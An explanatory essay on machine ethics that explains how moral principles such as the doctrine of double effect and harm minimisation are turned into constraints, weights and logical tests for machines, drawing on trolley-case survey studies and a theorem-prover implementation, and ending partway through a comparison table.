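# Turning Moral Principles into Numerical Constraints on Machines

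## From a moral principle to a number: the steps and the basic ideas

Machine ethics is the study of how to build moral decision-making into computers, robots and other automated systems. It draws on two older subjects. Normative ethics, mostly the work of philosophers, is the study of which actions are right and wrong. Descriptive ethics, mostly the work of psychologists, is the study of which actions people believe to be right and wrong. Before a driverless car or a program that allocates donated kidneys can use the results of either, somebody has to restate them as a formula, a limit, a weight or a ranking, so that a computer can calculate whether a given behaviour satisfies them.

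In *Engineering Moral Machines*, Fisher, List and colleagues distinguish two ways to build a moral principle into a machine. Engineers can write rules that constrain the machine, or they can train it on examples labelled with the right answer. Training doesn't require a finished moral theory, but it does require labels that people accept, and the trained system may be unable to explain its choices. Written rules are well suited to formal proof, provided that someone can write them. That is hard even for a principle most people would accept at once, such as not killing one person as a means of saving five.

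### The trolley cases and a first test

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two narrow tracks. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and the tram will kill anyone in its way. Foot assumed that the driver should steer towards the one. Yet most people would be appalled at a judge who framed and executed an innocent man to stop a mob from killing five hostages, although this would also sacrifice one life to save five.

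In the switch case of *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) let a bystander decide whether to turn the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one workman instead of five. She thought turning it was permissible. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to shove a very heavy man off a bridge into its path, and everyone she asked said this was impermissible. To explain such differences, she considered a test under which the agent uses the one to save the five only if the rescue would have failed if the one had vanished just beforehand.

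A program can run this test if it has a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations for working out what would happen under each possible action. Let A be 1 if the agent acts, P be 1 if the one person is present, and S be 1 if the five survive. In the switch case S = A, because turning the trolley saves the five whether or not anyone is on the side track. In the footbridge case S = A × P, because without the man nothing stops the trolley. The program sets A to 1, changes P from 1 to 0 and works out S again. The result is a counterfactual, which is what would have happened in the same case if something had been different (usually the action, but here the person's presence). The program allows turning the trolley because S stays at 1, and forbids pushing the man because S drops to 0.

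The test gives the right answers so far, but Thomson then bent the side track round until it rejoined the main track, so that the trolley would come back and hit the five unless the body of the one stopped it. The equation is S = A × P, as on the footbridge, and the program forbids turning the trolley. Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference, and judged that the agent may turn the trolley. The test can also allow too much. In a case she took from Foot, a hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a patient whom nobody can move. The gas would save the five whether or not that patient were there, so the program allows the hospital to make it, but Thomson thought this plainly impermissible.

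Judged by her verdicts, the program gets two of the four cases wrong. It is stricter than its source, since she offered the condition as necessary but not sufficient for using someone, but she doubted that any plausible refinement would help with the loop case. Her own proposal depends on whether the agent redirects an existing threat onto fewer people, and whether the steps taken to do so themselves infringe a right of the victim. Turning a trolley doesn't infringe a right, whereas shoving someone does, even if no harm follows. A programmer who adopted this proposal would need a list of rights.

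### Double effect and harm minimisation

The ban on harming as a means has a longer history in the doctrine of double effect, the principle that a harm may be allowed as an unintended side effect of a sufficiently good end, though not as a means to it. A means is an effect the plan relies on to reach its goal; a side effect is foreseen but not relied on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas on self-defence and gives the usual four conditions:

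1. The act itself is good, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not what produces the good one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

Plausible versions also require the agent to look for less harmful alternatives. In the Catholic tradition, the ban on killing the innocent as a means is absolute. Secular versions can be weaker, allowing harm as a means but requiring a larger benefit to justify it than the same harm would need as a side effect.

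Programmers who try to implement the doctrine face what philosophers call the problem of closeness. Foot illustrated it with a party of cave explorers trapped by rising water behind a fat man stuck in the exit. They blast him out with dynamite and plead that they never wanted to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". The plea is absurd, but a program that applied the doctrine literally would reach a very similar conclusion. In the footbridge case, the man's body stops the trolley, and his death contributes nothing to stopping it. A causal model with separate variables for the body and the death would therefore classify the death as a side effect, while a model that merged them would classify it as a means. The doctrine does not specify how finely to divide events, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy no clear solution has emerged.

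Harm minimisation avoids this trouble. It is the principle that one should choose the available action with the least total expected harm. Foot's driver follows it in doing "the least injury he can". Applied without restriction, it justifies the switch, the shove, the loop and the gas, since one death is fewer than five.

Foot pointed out that in real life the man on the track might find a foothold and survive. If his chance of escape is 0.3, turning the trolley causes 0.7 expected deaths. Expected utility generalises this by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Averaging in this way is a choice, and *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) instead compares options by their worst case, on the ground that the possibilities need not be equally likely. In one of its examples, moving right risks a violation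 of cost 2 and staying put has a certain cost of 1, so the agent stays. If moving right had no other cost, an agent that minimised expected cost would move whenever the chance of the violation was below one half.

### Four forms of a moral requirement

A machine that acts repeatedly needs a policy, a rule that tells it which action to take in each situation. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (Sileno and Zurek, 2026) treats norms as conditions for a policy to satisfy and values as quantities for it to maximise. The machine then picks the most valuable action that the norms allow. There are other ways to combine norms and values, and different methods can give different answers even on a very small problem.

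*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a set of trolley-like test environments for artificial agents. One case has three options: do nothing and five people die, throw a switch and three die, or push a bystander and one dies. Suppose we add a one-in-a-thousand risk that, if the agent throws the switch, the rescue will work only because somebody's body stops the trolley.

| Option | Expected deaths | Probability of using a person as a means |
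|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0 |
| Throw the switch | 3 | 0.001 |
| Push | 1 | 1 |

A hard constraint rules an action out whatever its benefits. If the limit on the probability of using someone is 0.01, pushing is ruled out, and the machine chooses the switch because it leads to fewer deaths than doing nothing. A weighted cost adds a penalty that other terms can outweigh. If using a person counts as much as one death, the totals are 5 for doing nothing, 3.001 for the switch and 2 for pushing, so the machine pushes. In a lexical order, a lower norm matters only when the options tie on every higher one. With "use nobody" at the top, the machine does nothing and five people die, because the probability of using someone is 0 for doing nothing and 0.001 for the switch, so the numbers of deaths are never compared.

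An after-the-fact score grades the policy without affecting its choice of action. Rosen and colleagues give each norm a mark from 0 to 1, then average the marks with weights so uneven that they imitate a lexical order. For two norms, with 0.01 as the smallest difference that should matter, the weights are 200 and 1. With "use nobody" as the higher norm, doing nothing scores 0.995, the switch 0.996 and the push 0.004. The switch scores highest because the weights preserve the lexical order only for differences of at least 0.01, and its risk is 0.001.

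The weighted cost can produce all three verdicts, depending on the weight. The machine pushes if the weight is below about 2, throws the switch if it is between about 2 and 2,000, and does nothing if it is above 2,000. Whoever sets the weight therefore makes the moral decision, even though setting it may look like tuning.

When every option breaks a hard constraint, the acceptable region is empty and the machine has no answer. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) therefore softens the constraint, with a program that rejects an action that breaks a strict rule only if some other action breaks none. Below the strict rules, the program works lexically, with protection of life at priority 100 and truthfulness at 50. These numbers give only an order and don't mean that life is twice as important as truth. If an attacker asks where a person is, the program prefers a lie, although nobody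 programmed an exception for lying to attackers. When two actions tie at every level, the program reports that it cannot decide.

### The five choices

Every conversion in the following sections requires someone to make five choices that the mathematics does not determine. The first is which features of a situation count. Drechsler and Plump's program, for example, receives a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether an action involves a deliberate lie. If an earlier step has wrongly classified manipulation as honest advice, the program's reasoning will be formally correct, but its decision may still be wrong. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a review of how researchers test moral reasoning in language models, found no general method for identifying the morally relevant features of a new case.

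Measuring harm also requires a baseline, the default action to compare against. Foot's driver kills five people by doing nothing, while Thomson's bystander who does nothing only lets five die, even though the trolley moves the same way in both stories. A program that treats inaction as neutral will not attribute the five deaths to anyone in either story.

Thresholds and weights are easiest to see in kidney exchange, where a program matches patients who have a willing but incompatible donor with other such pairs. In *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan compared the points that two American programmes awarded before 2016. Both gave a large bonus to patients whose immune systems would reject at least 80 per cent of donors. A patient at 80 per cent thus ranked far above one at 75 and level with one at 98. In one programme, being treated at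 the same centre as the donor earned 3 points and being 17 years old earned 2. In the other, these earned 25 and 100. It is unlikely that both sets of weights were right.

Last, somebody must decide whose judgments the numbers should reflect. A German commission on automated driving, set up in 2016, prohibited using victims' ages in crash decisions, while surveys found that the public would typically spare the young.

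### What people judge and what is right

The philosopher David Hume pointed out in 1739 that no set of purely factual premises entails a conclusion about what ought to be done. A survey showing that most people would spare the young therefore does not by itself establish that a car ought to do so. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies this point to machines that learn values from records of human choices. One reply is to assume a moral framework and use the data only to estimate its parameters, but the framework is then a moral commitment that did not come from the data. Kierans and colleagues distinguish predicting how a population will answer a moral question from validly deriving an answer from a stated principle, and a system can succeed at either task while failing at the other.

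One reason to use people's moral judgments is that a machine working among people has to predict how they will act and what they will object to, and they need some idea of what it will do. Another is that people have to be willing to accept the machine. Bonnefon and colleagues argue that even the best moral program does no good if people refuse to use it. In one survey reported in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021), 76 per cent of respondents preferred cars that save the most lives. But on a scale of 1 to 100, they rated their willingness to buy a car that would sacrifice its own passengers at 19, and one that would protect its passengers at 50.

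Neither reason shows that the judgments are correct, but Savulescu and colleagues argue that they are at least evidence. No moral theory is universally accepted, and the existing theories rest partly on intuitions about cases, usually those of a few philosophers. If philosophers' intuitions count as evidence, it is hard to see why the public's should not. Wide agreement across cultures adds support, though bias can cancel that support.

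Large majorities once held views about women and race that now look like prejudice, and answers to trolley problems shift with the respondent's mood and the question's wording. Savulescu and colleagues therefore want to screen survey results for such biases and then test what remains against several moral theories. The public's preference for saving women over men fails this test because none of the three theories they consider supports it. Utilitarianism (maximise total well-being) and contractualism (choose as if you did not know which of the people you would be) both support the public's preference for saving the greater number. Savulescu and colleagues admit they have no set method for handling a popular intuition that some theories support and others reject.

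*Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) proposes a computational version of reflective equilibrium, the method, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. The principles are written as formulas or code, and the judgments are measured in representative samples of experts and the public. Researchers compare the two on a growing set of test cases and revise one or the other where they conflict. Suppose a kidney program gives priority to patients in better general health. Tests on patient data might show that it disadvantages poorer people, who tend to have more illnesses. The researchers would then revise the formula and test again.

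The proposal acknowledges that the researchers who would run the process come mostly from Western, educated, rich countries, and that moral ideas that resist formalisation may drop out. A more serious problem is that the method requires researchers to give something up when principles and verdicts conflict, but doesn't determine what. Thomson kept her verdict on the loop case and gave up the principle about using people, but someone else could keep the principle and conclude that turning the trolley in that case is wrong. Verdicts can also change. By 2008 Thomson had changed her mind about the switch case and argued that the bystander should leave the trolley alone.

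## The trolley experiments: what people judge and how widely they agree

Thomson tested her principles against her own verdicts and those of the people she asked. Psychologists have since put similar cases to many thousands of people and recorded their permissibility judgments, which are yes-or-no answers or ratings of whether an action is morally permissible. Someone who wants to build double effect into a machine because people already accept it needs to know how much weight people give to whether a harm is a means or a side effect, and whether people elsewhere agree.

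For *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), Hauser, Cushman and colleagues collected answers from about 5,000 visitors to the Moral Sense Test website. Their main comparisons used only the first dilemma each person saw, because one answer can influence the next. In the switch case, 89 per cent said that a passenger on the runaway train may turn it towards the one person. Only 11 per cent permitted the shove in the footbridge case.

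This gap of 78 percentage points may not be due to double effect alone, because the two cases differ in at least three ways. The man on the footbridge dies as a means of stopping the train, the agent has to touch him, and the shove creates a new threat instead of redirecting an existing one. Hauser and colleagues therefore wrote two versions of the loop case that were meant to differ only in the first of these ways. In one version, the body of a heavy man on the loop stops the train. In the other, the man stands in front of a heavy object that would stop the train without him. In both, the agent throws a switch and the man dies. Fifty-six per cent of participants said the agent may throw the switch when the man's body stops the train, compared with 72 per cent when the object does.

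The difference was now 16 points, about a fifth of the original gap. Most people also agreed with Thomson that the agent may turn the train in the ordinary loop case, but a machine with a hard constraint against harming anyone as a means would refuse to turn it.

### Separating the features

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, used the same website to test three principles: harm by action is worse than harm by omission, harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, and harm by physical contact is worse than harm without it. They wrote 18 pairs of scenarios, six for each principle, and tried to change only one feature within each pair. The 332 participants rated every scenario from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory).

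In one group of scenarios, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge, so that his body slows a runaway boxcar and saves five people. Frank pushes the man off, which adds physical contact. Jeff could pull a lever to keep the man from falling but doesn't, which makes the harm an omission rather than an action. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track and also drops a man in front of it there, so the harm to the man is a side effect rather than the means of saving the five. Compared with Evan, Frank scored 1.07 points lower, Jeff 0.70 higher and Dennis 0.50 higher.

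The ratings differed in the predicted direction in all 18 pairs of scenarios, and significantly in 17. On a scale whose ends are six points apart, the average difference over the six pairs for each comparison was 0.89 points for action and omission, 0.47 for contact, and 0.46 for means and side effect. Without one pair, labelled "Burning", the average for means and side effect falls to 0.32.

In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) proposed that people object to personal force rather than to physical contact. Personal force is force that the agent's own muscles exert on the victim, as in pushing with the hands or with a pole. Opening a trapdoor with a switch doesn't count, because gravity moves the victim. They recruited people in public places in New York and Boston, and each person judged one of four versions of the footbridge case. Pushing by hand and pushing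 with a pole received similar ratings, so contact made no detectable difference. Ratings were also similar whether the trapdoor switch was next to the victim or far away. But people rated using the pole about 0.4 of a standard deviation less acceptable than using the nearby switch, although the agent touches nobody in either case.

All four versions use the man as a means, so a further experiment varied both that feature and personal force. Some of its 366 participants judged a loop case without personal force, in which the man dies either as a means or as a side effect. The others judged a case in which a man stands on a narrow footbridge between the agent and a switch that would save the five. The agent either runs across, knocking him off as a side effect, or deliberately pushes him out of the way. Participants rated only the deliberate push significantly lower than the other cases. Ratings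 of the two loop cases did not differ reliably, which contradicts the earlier result. Greene and colleagues blame the wording of the earlier experiment, which called the victim himself a "heavy object" in only one version.

The deliberate push raises the problem of closeness again. The agent needs the man out of the way but gains nothing from his injury, so a program that applied the distinction between means and side effects literally could classify the harm as a side effect. Greene and colleagues counted the harm as a means because the push itself was both harmful and necessary.

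They then returned to the 2006 data and used the same two features to sort the 19 scenarios that involved an action. The average ratings, on the 1-to-7 scale, were as follows.

| | No personal force | Personal force |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a side effect | 4.25 | 4.53 |
| Harm as a means | 3.58 | 2.92 |

Here harm as a means received lower ratings even without personal force, though the effect was weaker. Let M be 1 if the harm is a means and F be 1 if the agent uses personal force. One equation reproduces the table:

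rating = 4.25 − 0.67M + 0.28F − 0.94MF

Four coefficients can always reproduce four averages, so the fit is not evidence for the equation, and the 0.28 coefficient is not statistically distinguishable from zero. But separate penalties for using someone and for force would not be enough. Using someone lowers the average by 0.67 points without force and by 1.61 with it, so the formula also needs a term for the combination.

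To turn these ratings into a constraint, somebody would also have to choose a cut-off. If the machine may take only actions rated at least 4, the rule forbids harming as a means, with or without force. If the cut-off is 3.5, the rule forbids harming as a means only when it involves force. The scale doesn't determine the cut-off, because 1 means forbidden and 4 means permissible, and nobody told the participants where between the two an action stops being forbidden.

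### The size of the difference

In *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, Feltz and May (2017) combined 101 studies covering 24,058 participants. They included unpublished work, because studies that find no effect are less likely to appear in journals. To compare studies that used different scales, they divided the gap between the average ratings by a measure of how much individual ratings varied.

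| Who judged the cases | Means involved personal contact | No personal contact |
|---|---|---|
| Different people judged each case | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| The same people judged both | 0.71 | 0.24 |

Suppose we pick one person who rated the side-effect case and another who rated the means case. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.99 means the first person will give the higher rating about 76 times in 100. With a difference of 0.41, this falls to about 61, and with no difference it would be 50. The 95 per cent confidence interval around the 0.41 runs from 0.02 to 0.80, so the true average could be close to zero or fairly large.

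Studies with yes-or-no answers found a similar pattern. In cases without contact, the odds of calling the act permissible were 2.18 times as high when the harm was a side effect as when it was a means. If 56 per cent of people permitted harm as a means, this ratio implies that about 74 per cent would permit it as a side effect, which is close to what Hauser and colleagues found. But replications of their loop comparison have had mixed results. Zimmerman found 89 per cent approval for both versions in 2013, and May found 77 per cent for both in unpublished work. Feltz and May think such studies probably had too few participants to detect a small difference.

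Feltz and May describe several ways to interpret the result. People may be reacting to something like violence, in which case the distinction between means and side effect doesn't itself affect their judgments. They doubt this, because a small difference remains without contact and some studies found one for damage to property or loss of money. Or people may care about the distinction itself, and contact helps them notice it without being a reason for their judgment. The two interpretations would lead to different programs. If contact only helps people notice the distinction, a programmer who wants to follow their judgments should treat a lethal switch and a lethal shove alike whenever both use the victim as a means. If people object to violence, a rule that covers the switch goes beyond what they believe.

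The average may also combine people for whom the difference is 1 with people for whom it is 0. If the population were split evenly between them, the studies would report about 0.5. Hauser and colleagues have some data that fit this possibility. They contacted people who had judged one of the two loop versions in a way compatible with drawing the distinction, and 207 of them judged the other version an average of about 20 weeks after the first. Of these, 33 per cent permitted the side effect and rejected the means, and the rest judged both versions alike. The share among all participants would presumably be lower, since this group left out everyone whose first answer had already ruled out the distinction.

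A modest average is weak support for a hard constraint. A weighted penalty seems to fit better, although if the population is split, a medium weight will be too low for some people and too high for nearly everyone else.

The experiments don't help a programmer set the weight either, though the machine's choice among all three options in the *MoralityGym* example depended on it. In the trolley cases of both Hauser and colleagues and Greene and colleagues, one person dies to save five, so a drop of half a point on a rating scale doesn't show whether saving ten people, or a hundred, would make up for using someone as a means.

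### Reasons that people can and cannot give

A programmer could try asking people which rules they follow instead of inferring the rules from their judgments. Cushman and colleagues tested how well this would work by showing participants pairs of scenarios they had judged differently, in the direction one of the principles predicts, and asking them to explain why. They counted an explanation as adequate if it named a real difference between the scenarios that could account for the judgments.

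People gave adequate explanations for 81 per cent of the pairs about action and omission and 60 per cent of those about contact, but only 32 per cent of those about means and side effects. In another 22 per cent of the means cases, they said they were unsure how to justify their answers, and in 17 per cent they denied any moral difference between two scenarios they had just rated differently.

Hauser and colleagues found much the same. Of 330 people who permitted the switch, rejected the shove and explained their answers without adding assumptions to the story, 30 per cent gave an adequate reason. The figure was somewhat higher among those who had read moral philosophy (41 per cent) than among those who had not (27 per cent). For the two loop cases, which were meant to differ in whether the harm was a means or a side effect, 3 of 23 people could explain their answers. This group is very small,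 partly because the researchers discarded 45 other explanations that at least one of the two coders had classed as blank or as adding assumptions.

An interviewer who only wrote down people's stated rules would thus probably record that doing harm is worse than allowing it, but might miss double effect, which researchers have to infer from patterns of judgment. But a rule can fit people's judgments without being one they would want a machine to follow. Many participants identified contact as the reason for their answers and then rejected it. One wrote, "I guess I was fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive".

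Greene and colleagues use a similar point against philosophers who defend double effect because it seems intuitively right. If the intuition is strong mainly when the agent uses muscular force, those philosophers have to explain why muscular force should matter morally or admit that the intuition is a poor guide. A defender could reply that the intuition is sound and personal force only exaggerates it. The data are compatible with that reply, since a small difference in judgments remains without force, but they do not show that the judgments behind this difference are sound.

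### The same order at different levels

The sample of Hauser and colleagues is weaker evidence of wide agreement than its coverage of 120 countries suggests. In the comparison of the switch and the footbridge, 2,218 of the 2,646 people were from the United States, 24 were from India, and 31 were from Brazil.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, drew much broader data from a side feature of the Moral Machine, a website built mainly to survey opinions about crashes of driverless cars. About 70,000 people, with at least 200 from each country, answered the switch, loop and footbridge cases in random order, in ten languages. Averaged over countries, 81 per cent chose to sacrifice the one person in the switch case, 72 per cent in the loop case and 51 per cent in the footbridge case. The three cases ranked in the same order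 in all 42 countries.

The 9-point drop between the switch and the loop bears most directly on double effect, because neither case involves personal force. The text also avoided calling the victim a heavy object, so the complaint about wording does not apply. The comparison is imperfect because the track has a different shape, and Awad and colleagues note that many people find it hard to decide whether the death in the loop is intended. Still, the difference was small but in the same direction in 42 countries, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

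Approval in the footbridge case was 51 per cent in the survey by Awad and colleagues, more than four times the 11 per cent that Hauser and colleagues found. Awad and colleagues asked what the man should do, while Hauser and colleagues asked what he may do. If anything, that change should have lowered approval, because people can think an act permissible without thinking that he should do it. Awad and colleagues point to other research in which approval of such sacrifices has risen over recent decades, reaching about 45 to 60 per cent among people born after 1990. Their sample was also unusual, in that 75 per cent of the roughly 20,000 participants who gave personal details were men, 75 per cent were under 32 and 73 per cent had been to college.

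The countries also differed widely, especially on the footbridge. If approval for the switch, loop and footbridge were 85, 75 and 60 per cent in one country and 70, 60 and 35 in another, both would rank the cases in the same order. But a machine that followed the local majority would push the man only in the first country. The ranking is enough to predict which of two actions people will object to more, but a program that has to act needs to know which actions people find acceptable.

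Some of the variation may reflect the social risk of endorsing the sacrifice rather than views about means and side effects. Awad and colleagues compared their results with relational mobility, a measure of how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Across the countries with data, relational mobility correlated with approval of the sacrifice at 0.67 for the switch, 0.56 for the loop and 0.64 for the footbridge. They suggest that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy, which is a greater risk where friends are hard to replace. This explanation is a conjecture, and the Asian countries account for most of the pattern. If it is right, a program fitted to one country's answers would partly learn which opinions are safe to hold there.

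Awad and colleagues think the shared order reflects basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) accepts the order but objects that they offered no evidence for this explanation. The objection seems fair, since a shared norm against attacking people could produce at least part of the same ranking.

In 2022 Bago, Kovacs and colleagues repeated the experiments on personal force and intention in 45 countries across every inhabited continent. The part on personal force had 7,744 participants before exclusions, according to figures Bago submitted with the manuscript. Personal force lowered ratings in all the cultural clusters, so the dislike of it looks widespread. In the United States and the Western cluster it also combined with intention much as it had in the original experiments. In the Eastern and Southern clusters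 the evidence for this combination was inconclusive and depended on which participants the researchers excluded. The evidence for the MF term in the equation above is therefore much weaker outside the West. Bago and colleagues found no strong link between the judgments and how individualist or collectivist people were.

### Intention in small-scale societies

Most participants in these surveys could read and use the internet, and there is less evidence from people who live differently. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes a study in which people from the remote Yalimo valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to choose the greater good over a moral rule, which is again a difference in how readily people make that choice.

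Most people judge an accidental wrong less harshly than an intentional one. But Awad and colleagues, summarising a 2016 study of small-scale societies by Barrett and colleagues and a later study, report that the importance of this distinction varies between cultures and that it disappears in some small-scale societies. If that is right, a machine that excused accidents everywhere would be applying a norm that some communities don't share.

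Those communities might still accept double effect, because a side effect is not an accident. Someone who causes harm by accident did not expect it, while someone who turns the trolley knows that the man will die. Among the studies Feltz and May analyzed in which the same people rated both cases on a scale, the largest difference between means and side effects was 1.86, about three times the average. It came from Abarbanell and Hauser's (2010) work on Mayan moral judgments. One might have expected a small difference there, since people who give little weight to whether harm was accidental could be expected to give even less to the subtler distinction between means and side effects. However, the harmful means in that study involved personal contact, so the difference may reflect contact as much as intention.

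### Artificial cases

A common objection to all these experiments is that trolley cases are unrealistic. A man's body would probably not stop a train, and people who doubt that it would might reject the shove simply because they expect six deaths. To check for this, Greene and colleagues asked participants after each judgment how likely the plan really was to turn out as described, better, or worse. People who expected a worse outcome rated the actions lower, but personal force still made a difference after the researchers adjusted for these expectations.

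Hauser and colleagues defend the artificiality of trolley cases as useful, because nobody has a personal stake in a stranger on an imaginary track and the experimenter can change one feature while holding the others fixed. Vision researchers show people artificial images such as black and white gratings for the same reason. Hauser and colleagues add that the method covers only a fragment of moral psychology.

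The reply is a good defence of the claim that a feature can affect judgment, but a weaker one of estimates of how much the feature will matter in a real decision. The effect of using someone as a means more than doubled when personal force was present, and real cases contain many other features that might strengthen or weaken it. Consent seems to be one. Feltz and May report a series of experiments on euthanasia in which it made no difference whether the patient's death was a means or a foreseen side effect. Whether the patient had asked to die mattered most, and a rule based on trolley cases alone would give that request no weight.

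LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects to using dilemmas as benchmarks for machines, where a benchmark is a set of test data with a measure of performance. When the data are survey answers, Hume's point applies, and a high score shows only that the machine agrees with the people surveyed. The choice of survey can also change what the machine does. In the footbridge case, a machine that matched the majority in the 2007 data would refuse to push the man, but one that matched the 42-country average would push him, because that average favoured pushing by 51 per cent to 49.

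## Double effect as a logical test a program can run

To make a machine treat harm as a means differently from harm as a side effect, programmers have to define the difference precisely enough for a computer to check. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, attempted this with a set of logical conditions and a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs from a list of axioms. An engineer could build a new system around the conditions or add them as a separate layer that checks what an existing system does.

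### From five conditions to four clauses

In the informal version, an action complies with the doctrine if it meets five conditions, C1 to C5:

1. The action is not forbidden in itself.
2. Its net benefit is greater than some positive amount, γ (gamma).
3. The agent intends only good effects, and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means of obtaining the good ones.
5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather the situation were different, so that it did not have to act.

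The fifth condition requires the agent to be reluctant to act. It doesn't follow from the other four, since an agent could satisfy those and still be glad of the chance to act. To check it, a program would have to work out what the agent would prefer in circumstances that don't exist. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left this condition for future work because such counterfactual reasoning is computationally hard.

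They turned the other four conditions into formal clauses, F1 to F4, using an extension of the event calculus, a logic for reasoning about how events change facts over time. The extension adds operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. These operators need special rules. Suppose a detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife, and the owner is Moe. Ordinary logic would let us replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the detective knows Moe is the killer, but the detective may not know that Moe owns the knife. Similarly, a driver who intends to overtake the car ahead doesn't necessarily intend to overtake the mayor, even if the mayor is driving it.

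An action passes F1 if the prover cannot show that it is forbidden. Someone has to supply the list of forbidden actions and the reasons for it. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021), which reuses these conditions, bases one of its simulations on the idea that killing is wrong because it cuts off the victim's chance of reaching any future goal.

F2 compares the following sum with γ:

net utility = the sum, over every moment up to a horizon H, of (utility of the facts the action starts − utility of the facts it ends)

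F3 has two parts. F3a requires a proof that the agent intends at least one good effect, and F2 must still hold when the program leaves out the other good effects. F3b requires that the prover be unable to show that the agent intends a bad effect.

F4 requires a proof that no bad effect is a means to a good one. To find out whether a man's death is a means of saving other people, the program deletes every formula that mentions him and checks whether the others still survive. His death is a means if they don't, and otherwise a side effect. This is close to the test Thomson considered.

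### The switch and the footbridge

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated the switch and footbridge cases with two people on the main track instead of five, and a third person as the possible victim. Each death has a utility of −1, every other fact has a utility of 0, and γ is 0.5.

Turning the trolley starts one bad fact, the third person's death, which contributes −1. The formula also subtracts the value of bad facts that the action ends, but the two people on the main track are still alive when the agent acts, so their deaths are not yet facts that the action could end. On this reading, the total is −1 and the switch fails F2. It passes only if preventing a death counts as ending it, which makes the total for each moment −1 − (−2) = 1, above 0.5.

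Govindarajulu and Bringsjord don't state this explicitly, but they probably meant it. The good effect the agent intends in F3a has to come from the same lists of facts, and the only good effects here are the prevented deaths. They also note that the number of people on the main track doesn't matter as long as it is greater than one. With only one person, the total would be 0 and switching would fail the test.

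A threshold of 0.5 is easy to pass. Killing 99 people as a side effect of saving 100 also scores 1 per moment, the same as killing one to save two. The score also grows with the horizon, because the formula adds up every moment. The switch scores 10 over 10 moments and 30 over 30, so with a γ of 20 it would fail at the shorter horizon and pass at the longer one. A longer horizon therefore makes F2 easier to satisfy whenever the net benefit per moment is positive. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe a longer horizon as giving a stronger version of the doctrine, which is true of F3b and F4 because they then cover more effects.

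Both actions pass F1 and F3. The program derives the agent's intention from the axioms rather than by observing the agent. The axioms state that the agent ought to save the two people and that it believes this, and a rule of the logic turns an obligation the agent accepts into an intention. Nothing in the axioms implies that the agent intends the third person's death, even when it pushes.

The verdicts therefore differ only because of F4. When the program deletes everything about the third person, the other two still survive in the switch case but not in the footbridge case, so the program rejects the push.

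Simulating the trolley's movements with and without the action took 1.7 seconds for the switch and 1.4 for the footbridge. Checking F1 and F3 took 0.57 seconds for both cases together. The prover took 0.49 seconds to confirm that the switch satisfies F4 and 0.055 to show that the push violates it. The total was a little over four seconds, but each case involved fewer than 40 formulae. Larger problems could take far longer, and no prover for this kind of logic can guarantee an answer to every question.

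Getting these two cases right is weak evidence that the program has captured double effect, because a program with the single rule "never push anyone" would give the same verdicts. People also may not want machines to follow the rules that humans apply to each other. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite a 2015 experiment by Malle and colleagues in which people judged such dilemmas differently when the agent was a robot.

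### The loop case and triple effect

The loop case is a better test, because the agent throws a switch but still relies on the victim's body. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord discuss this case but don't simulate it. Turning the trolley would fail F4, because the rescue depends on the man on the loop, which makes his death a means. Yet most moral philosophers, and most people in the surveys described earlier, think the agent may turn it.

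The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to deal with the loop case. She distinguishes acting in order that a harm occur, which is wrong, from acting because it will occur, which may be permissible. The agent in the loop case turns the trolley to get it away from the people on the main track. This creates a new problem, because the trolley would return to hit them if the man were not there to stop it. The agent goes ahead because the trolley will hit the man, but does not aim to hit him.

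Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe triple effect as allowing a harm to be a means as long as the agent does not explicitly intend it. This amounts to keeping their clauses F1 to F3 and dropping F4. The loop case then passes, but so does the footbridge case, because the push failed only F4. Getting Kamm's verdict on the push would require adding an axiom that anyone who pushes a man into the path of a trolley intends the trolley to hit him.

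Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, separate the cases differently. For double effect, their program checks whether the five would have been saved if the trolley had not hit the man. For triple effect, it also checks whether the trolley would have hit him if nobody had pushed him. In the loop case he is already on the track, so the trolley would have hit him without a push, and triple effect permits the action. They add a variant in which the loop is empty until the agent pushes a man onto it. Without the push, the trolley would not have hit him, so both doctrines forbid the action.

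The table compares the verdicts of the two versions of triple effect with those of double effect.

| Case | Double effect (F1 to F4) | F1 to F3 only | Triple effect in Pereira and Saptawijaya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | allowed | allowed | allowed |
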